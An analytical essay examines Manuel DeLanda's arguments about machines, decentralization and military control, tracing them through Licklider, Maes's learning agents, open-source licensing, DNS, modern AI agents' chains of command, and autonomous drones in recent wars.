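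The aftermath bears out DeLanda's advice. Within weeks, DARPA set up a central team to coordinate responses to such emergencies. Newspaper coverage of computing also changed. In *A History of Virulence*, Casilli identifies 1988 as the turning point in a press campaign about computer contagion that he calls a moral panic. The attack had hurt the researchers who used the network and strengthened the argument for policing it. The episode also shows that hackers did not share a political program, since Morris had the same skills as the people DeLanda admired, and DeLanda called him a hacker too.

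### An alliance with a process that has no goals

Instead of sabotage, DeLanda proposed letting the resources of the machinic phylum "work on our side". The rough summary of his argument below draws on the closing passage and Protevi's outline.

1. People can build the same self-organizing processes into different machines, so the processes do not determine whether a machine replaces its user or works with one.
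2. Demons and similar techniques are necessary for robotic intelligence, and they can also run an interface that keeps a person involved.
3. An army takes time to fit a new kind of machine into its doctrine.
4. During that time, people outside the army can experiment with other uses.
5. Sabotage damages the resources they need for those experiments.
6. They should therefore use the time to build interfaces and networks that join people and machines.

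This is a reasonable argument for trying, but it does not show that the attempt will succeed. That conclusion also requires that what the outsiders build will survive once the army has worked out its doctrine. The phrase "on our side" seems to assume this, but nothing in DeLanda's account of the phylum supports it.

A process without goals can't prefer human partners or anything else, as DeLanda's own favourite example shows. He told Dery that a hurricane is literally a motor, because it concentrates heat in a reservoir and circulates it through temperature differences, and that it assembles itself. But a hurricane is indifferent to the people underneath it.

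DeLanda's blacksmith, who works with the metal's tendencies, suggests a more modest reading. Outsiders can "ally" themselves with self-organization by learning how to use it, even if it doesn't inherently favor them. Unfortunately, the army's engineers can learn the same thing, and they have a larger budget.

Biology provides a better answer. The fig tree and its insect have no shared purpose either, but natural selection maintains their partnership because neither can reproduce without the other. Something similar can happen to machines, without any goal in the technology, when people buy what they can use and manufacturers make more of whatever sells. This may be why personal computers became easier to use. But this selection depends on the buyers, and an army buys for other reasons. The partnership between people and machines would also last only as long as they depended on each other.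 The robot historian's picture of humans as pollinators implies much the same time limit on symbiosis as Licklider's forecast.

Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick, admired the book but gave little weight to the alliance. In *Machines and Technocultural Complexity*, a 1995 review article in *Theory, Culture & Society*, he read the book as a study of the limits of power. On his reading, institutions sacrifice efficiency for uniformity when they face little competition. When war or markets put them under more pressure, they must let lower levels make decisions or break down under the volume of reports and orders. Land thought this happened without anyone intending it, "occasional rallying cries notwithstanding".

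Land's best example comes from DeLanda. In the nineteenth century, the conoidal bullet, a pointed rifle bullet, made infantry accurate at much greater distances. Soldiers in a solid block became easy targets, so commanders had to spread them out. Officers could not direct every movement of scattered men, so the soldiers had to use more initiative, and no reformer had to persuade the army that this was good. Land expected computer networks to have the same effect, in which case the hackers were hardly necessary.

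Land's reading fits most of the military history better than DeLanda's closing appeal does, but it is weaker on DeLanda's main worry, that machines would take decisions away from people. Competition may force a headquarters to give up decisions, but they could go to machines instead of people, as when a missile picks its own target. DARPA gave speed as its reason for automating missile defence, and competition rewards speed. Even if Land is right about competitive pressure, somebody still has to design systems that leave the decisions to people, and DeLanda wanted interface designers to do that.

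### Who paid for the counterweight

The military funded much of this work at the start. According to a footnote in the original printing of Licklider's essay, the Air Force largely supported the background research. Engelbart prepared his 1962 report for the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. That year Licklider became the first head of ARPA's computing office, and in that role he funded Engelbart's laboratory and the time-sharing project at MIT, where many of the hackers worked. ARPA, the Air Force and NASA paid for the system that Engelbart demonstrated in 1968.

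Licklider also had military users in mind. To show why people needed to work with computers in real time, he imagined a general waiting more than a week for a program to run, by which time the battle was over. He thought a corporation president would want a computer partner only as a hobby, but a commander might have only ten minutes to make a critical decision. The armed forces paid for both military automation and civilian partnership, so DeLanda cannot draw his line between them.

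DeLanda can still draw the distinction between designs. Licklider reported laboratory experiments in which operators who coordinated informally around one large display had important advantages over operators at separate consoles whose work a computer tried to coordinate. These experiments came from the world DeLanda was criticizing, and they are evidence for his view of command.

DeLanda went further in his 1998 lecture, claiming that Silicon Valley's growth "owed very little" to large flows of government and military money. He relied on AnnaLee Saxenian's comparison with Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Engineers in Silicon Valley moved often between firms and shared what they knew, while the Boston companies kept their work secret and their authority centralized. Both regions suffered in the downturn of the 1980s, and Silicon Valley recovered through new small firms. The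 passages he quotes explain how the region adapted, but not who bought its early products.

Historians who have traced Silicon Valley's funding disagree with DeLanda. In a 2000 essay on the military's role in the making of Silicon Valley, Stuart Leslie called the armed forces the biggest "angel" investor. Lockheed's missile division was the area's largest employer for years. The region's later growth depended on integrated circuits, and the first market for these chips was the US government. According to the economist John Tilton's figures, the government bought every integrated circuit that American firms sold in 1962, when the average price was about $50.

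The same figures are also the best defence of DeLanda's larger argument. By 1968 the average chip price had dropped to $2.33 and the government's share to 37 per cent. The government's early orders had paid for the experience that made chips cheap, and cheap chips attracted customers who did not need the government's permission. DeLanda had made this argument in 1991, which makes the 1998 claim even odder. In Protevi's outline of the second chapter, the military nurtures the transistor and the chip because they are too expensive for the market to sustain, and loses control of them once they enter the market.

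The military could not take back the personal computer, but it could still pay for a separate line of chips and decide how they were used. According to the outline, it was monopolizing a later generation of very fast chips to develop predatory machines. The Pentagon had started that program in 1980, when commercial customers had become so important to chip makers that it could no longer count on the chip makers to design for its needs.

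## Does decentralization prevent control?

The spread of cheap chips had not reduced the military's control over its own machines. A few years after his 1991 book, DeLanda grew more cautious about what decentralization could do. He explained why in "Meshworks, Hierarchies and Interfaces", an essay in John Beckmann's collection *The virtual dimension* (1998).

### Uniform parts and diverse parts

In 1991 DeLanda mostly asked who makes the decisions. P2P Foundation's *Hierarchies and Meshworks Are Always Mixed* reproduces a later passage in which he also asks whether the parts of a structure are alike. For DeLanda, a hierarchy sorts people into uniform ranks joined by a chain of command, while a meshwork connects different things without making them alike. His examples of meshworks are a market, where prices link people with different needs, and an ecosystem, where food webs link different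 species.

A network can have decentralized routing but uniform machines, as the ARPANET did. The uniformity of its IMPs, the computers that routed its traffic, caused trouble in 1973, when they all responded in the same way to false distances from the IMP at Harvard.

DeLanda also thought that pure cases were rare, because hierarchies and meshworks tend to produce each other. A small-town market may contain a wholesaler big enough to move prices by dumping or withholding goods. The great medieval fairs developed layers, with a money market at the top, luxury goods below it and grain at the bottom. Conversely, governments, churches and universities are hierarchies, but together they form a meshwork because nothing above them coordinates them.

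DeLanda warned against idealizing decentralized meshworks. Because they grow by drift, they may develop in ways nobody wants. Hierarchies can at least pursue a goal, and he wanted some institutions to keep that ability.

### An assistant that learns from its user

DeLanda applied this distinction to software agents, programs that do jobs such as sorting mail for a user. In symbolic AI, one of the two main ways to build them in the 1990s, the designer writes down in advance what the task involves and what users want. De Landa (1995) had described minds built this way as a few large modules connected by central representations. Such an agent contains a fixed model of an "ideal user", and real users have to adapt to it, much as the machinist had to adapt to the program.

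The alternative was an agent that starts with little knowledge and learns from one person's habits. DeLanda drew on the work of Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT. In a 1994 article, Maes described a mail agent that records each message and what the user did with it. When a new message arrives, the agent looks for similar ones, predicts what the user will do and calculates a confidence level for that prediction.

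Suppose the user archived four of the five most similar messages and deleted the fifth. In a simplified version of the method, the agent predicts "archive" with a confidence of 0.8. The user has set two thresholds. Above the first, say 0.5, the agent suggests an action, and above the second, say 0.9, it acts without asking. Here it suggests archiving the message. If the user lowers the second threshold to 0.75, it archives the message without asking.

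After a few months, two users' agents would differ about as much as the users' habits do, which is the diversity DeLanda wanted. The second threshold, where the machine stops advising and starts acting, matters more for his 1991 worry about advisers that acquire executive powers. In Maes's design, the user sets that threshold.

In Rhizome's *the power structure itself may be rhizomatic*, a critic objected to DeLanda's optimism. A rhizome is a root system without a centre, and Deleuze and Guattari used the word for structures like DeLanda's meshworks. The critic based the argument on a later essay, in which Deleuze wrote that older institutions such as factories shaped people as a mould shapes metal, while newer forms of control resemble a mould that keeps changing its own shape. An agent that adapts to each user from moment to moment fits this description of control well.

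The critic pointed out that DeLanda's agent would be "constantly looking over the users shoulder". Employers were already counting keystrokes, and health insurers could use patterns of behaviour to sort people by risk. People who believe someone is watching them tend to behave more conventionally. Agents that adapt to their users might therefore make them more alike, and everything the users did would supply more data.

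The best reply to the critic is that this depends on where the record goes. If it stays on the user's own computer, an employer learns nothing from it. But the critic has found a gap in DeLanda's comparison, which concerns how an agent learns, because an agent can learn in the same way while reporting to someone else.

The critic's larger claim, that power itself has become decentralized, is more doubtful. According to a review in boundary 2, the media theorist Wendy Chun rejects the idea that discipline gave way to distributed networks. In her view, an older, repressive kind of power operates today through big technology companies. A company can collect data from millions of scattered people and still make its decisions centrally.

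### A leader whom anyone can leave

DeLanda found a working mixture of the two structures in open-source software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine code, which is practically unreadable to them. Most companies sell only the machine code, so their customers cannot change the product. Open-source programmers also publish the source code.

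DeLanda's *A Movement in Search of a Philosophy* (2001) discusses two hackers who tried to explain why this worked. Richard Stallman, who started the GNU project to write a free operating system, thought refusing to share a program with a neighbour was morally wrong. Eric Raymond studied hackers' customs and emphasized craftsmanship and reputation. DeLanda found the movement's philosophies "shallow and brittle" but thought this hardly mattered, because the movement's success came from collective consequences its leaders had not intended.

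One of his two main examples is Stallman's licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL). If contributors gave up their copyright, a company could take a shared program, improve it, and sell the result only as machine code. Under the GPL, contributors keep their copyright and let everyone copy and change their work, on the condition that anyone who distributes a changed version provides its source code under the same terms. A company that breaks this condition loses its permission and can be sued for copyright infringement.

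Sharing under the GPL rests on the threat of legal action. Some hackers preferred licences that did not require sharing, such as the one for Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system, and argued that these were freer. DeLanda wrote in 2001 that, as far as he knew, no court had tested the GPL. A court in Munich enforced it in 2004.

The licence is a poor example of an unintended consequence, though. Stallman had already announced in his 1985 *GNU Manifesto* that distributors would not be allowed to restrict further redistribution. DeLanda's better example is the software's reliability, which came from letting so many users find and fix errors and was not Stallman's moral reason for sharing.

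DeLanda's other example, the Linux operating system, also fits his argument well. Linus Torvalds, who started it, released new code constantly and gave motivated users responsibility for parts of it. DeLanda thought Torvalds had stumbled on this method more than planned it. Hundreds of people found errors that only users in their situation would notice. A small, informal group around Torvalds filtered their contributions, and he had the final say on the official version. DeLanda called the arrangement a hybrid of market and hierarchy. It resembled a market because it used local information, although nobody paid for anything.

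Torvalds could not force anyone to obey him. A contributor who disagreed could "fork" the project by copying the code and developing a rival version. Hackers discourage forks because they split the community and leave application programmers unsure which version will last. Still, the Berkeley system had forked at least three times by 2001, and its variants specialized in qualities such as security or portability.

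Being able to leave with the code probably protects contributors more than decentralized decisions do. Torvalds has the final say over Linux, so authority is highly centralized, but he keeps it only while people prefer his version. A machinist under Numerical Control could quit but could not take the factory's program and improve it.

### Control through shared rules

Galloway (2004) argued in *Protocol* that control survives decentralization in the rules computers must follow to communicate. He compared these protocols to traffic rules, which let drivers choose their own routes but require them all to stop at red lights. Leaving a network is harder when its value comes from being connected to everyone else.

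Galloway saw two opposed designs in the Internet. TCP/IP lets any computer exchange data with any other as an equal, while the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into numerical addresses, is a hierarchy. To find "www.rhizome.org", a computer first queries a root server, which directs it to the server responsible for "org". That server directs it to the one for "rhizome", which supplies the address. Computers often skip some of these steps by storing earlier answers. Whoever controls one level can cut off the names below it. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, called DNS the Web's "one centralized Achilles' heel".

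Galloway went too far when he wrote that an authority could make China vanish from the Internet within a day by changing the root. The change would disable names ending in ".cn" for computers that relied on that root, but the machines behind those names would keep their numerical addresses, and Chinese operators could set up their own root. The hierarchy does give someone power, but an institution decides whether to use it. In 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN, the organization that coordinates the root, to revoke Russia's domains, and ICANN refused, saying that it had to remain neutral.

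According to Tyler, DeLanda distinguished in a 1999 talk between unification, in which different things converge, and a "militaristic" imposition of uniformity. Internet standards were among his examples. This distinction offers a reply to Galloway, whose book came out later. TCP/IP connects a phone to a supercomputer without making them alike, and Galloway himself observes that protocols are largely indifferent to the content they carry. Galloway also considers protocol an improvement on other forms of social control and quotes DeLanda approvingly on institutional ecologies.

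The two are therefore closer than the subtitle of Galloway's book, *How Control Exists after Decentralization*, suggests. But DeLanda's distinction leaves open who writes the shared rules and what people lose by rejecting them. Anyone may design a different protocol, but a person who uses it alone can't communicate with anyone. boundary 2's *The Reticular Fallacy* criticizes defining power only as vertical and central. That definition misses cases such as a standard that people can't leave without losing contact with its other users.

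The Internet also has more centres than people commonly imagine. *Decentralisation*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, describes it as decentralized but not distributed in Paul Baran's terms, meaning that it has many hubs instead of a mesh of equal nodes. Several writers have used this structure to explain why governments and companies control more of the Internet than its pioneers expected.

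### Whom does a personal agent answer to?

Personal agents now do much more than file mail. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, used a web browser to fill in forms and order goods. The browser ran on OpenAI's computers, not the user's. OpenAI trained the agent to ask for approval before significant steps, such as placing an order, and to hand control back to the user when a site required a password.

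This is Maes's second threshold again, except that the company sets much of it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, ranks instructions in a "chain of command". OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, and then the user's. A user can change many defaults but cannot override the levels above.

Some of this is justified, because an agent that obeyed its user in everything would also help a thief. But under this ranking, the agent works for its user within limits set by others. The company can change those limits, or the model itself, without the user's consent, whereas the owner of a closed Macintosh at least kept the same machine until she replaced it.

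DeLanda's open-source example suggests a remedy, but the GPL provides only part of it, because it requires only people who distribute software to share the source code. A company that runs a modified GPL program on its own servers isn't distributing it, so it can keep its changes secret. The GNU Affero licence closes this gap for programs released under it.

Models with public weights, the numbers a model learns in training, come closer. In August 2025, for instance, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, which can run on a well-equipped personal computer. The user can keep the record of her habits at home, train the model further, and go on using it whatever the company does next. This restores something like the right to fork, but only partially, because developers often withhold the training data and few people could pay to train a large model from the beginning. The strongest models also tend to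 be available only through a company's servers.

The agents of 2025 adapted to individuals much as DeLanda had hoped, but the largest ones ran in a few companies' data centres. The Rhizome critic was right to distinguish between an agent's flexibility and its loyalty.

### How much centralization is too much?

DeLanda thought a society could find the right mixture of centralization and decentralization only through social experiments, not from theory. In the 2003 interview, he compared centralization to phosphorus, which feeds the soil in small amounts but poisons it in large ones. The threshold depends on the soil, so a farmer has to find it by trial. Too much centralization likewise harms a society by concentrating power, allowing corruption and taking skills away from people who only follow orders.

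This is a sensible position, but the experiments are harder than the comparison suggests. Although a farmer can test one plot and spare the rest, a society that lets its machinists' skills disappear can't easily get them back after it discovers the mistake. The people who would have to approve a less centralized trial are also often those who would lose power by it.

DeLanda wanted such an experiment in the army, with soldiers in the field making more of the decisions. By then the Pentagon appeared to be trying one. In *Chaoplexic warfare or the future of military organization*, Bousquet (2008) traces how American officers took up the science of self-organization that DeLanda had also drawn on. Advocates of "network-centric warfare" argued in 1998 that military operations "organize best from the bottom-up". In a tactic they called swarming, small units would share one picture of the battlefield,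 coordinate among themselves, attack from several directions at once and scatter before the enemy could respond.

Bousquet does not name DeLanda, but his account seriously challenges the hope that decentralization will weaken armies. It shows how a commander can stop directing each step and still control the result. He quotes two Pentagon theorists, David Alberts and Richard Hayes, who wanted commanders to set initial conditions that would produce the desired behaviour. Control, they wrote, "emerges from influencing the behaviors of independent agents".

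DeLanda can answer that he never thought decentralized armies were harmless, and that the Blitzkrieg was his main example of how well they fight. He wanted soldiers to have more discretion, and Bousquet doubts that the networks provided it. The links that let a squad see the whole battlefield also let a distant general watch the squad and interfere. Soldiers who rely on the shared picture may lose the ability to act on what they see themselves, and an enemy has an obvious reason to attack the system that supplies it. Bousquet concludes that doctrine and organization matter more than the equipment, which armies can use for "quite contrary purposes".

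The units in these plans could be "human or robotic", so a thoroughly decentralized swarm of drones could leave no decisions to soldiers.

### Do weapons now choose people?

In the 2003 interview, John Protevi asked DeLanda about the American drone that had killed six suspected al-Qaida members in Yemen. DeLanda replied that the predatory machines he had warned about had not yet arrived, because people had guided the drone remotely. The main change he saw was toward cheap satellite guidance that armies could add to existing bombs.

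The war in Ukraine has brought weapons much closer to the threshold. Radio jamming often cuts the link between a small drone and its pilot just before impact, so engineers developed software to steer the drone at the end. The pilot marks a target on the video screen, and the software tracks the target's image and guides the drone into it even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. She also found that Ukraine did not yet field fully autonomous weapons and that people still chose the targets.

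Other weapons seem to have gone further. United Nations experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but the experts did not establish that any drone had killed someone on its own. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. This claim comes from Russia's enemy and does not show that the drone selected people rather than vehicles.

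The evidence up to 2025 therefore supports a narrower claim than DeLanda's warning. Weapons that can select targets without a human decision very probably exist, but a confirmed case of one choosing and killing a person is harder to find. Such a case would also be hard to prove, because a drone's wreckage rarely shows whether its pilot had marked the victim before the link failed.

Rules may not keep people in the loop either. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not human approval of each target. An officer could satisfy that wording by choosing an area, a time limit and a type of target, then letting the machine select the individual targets.
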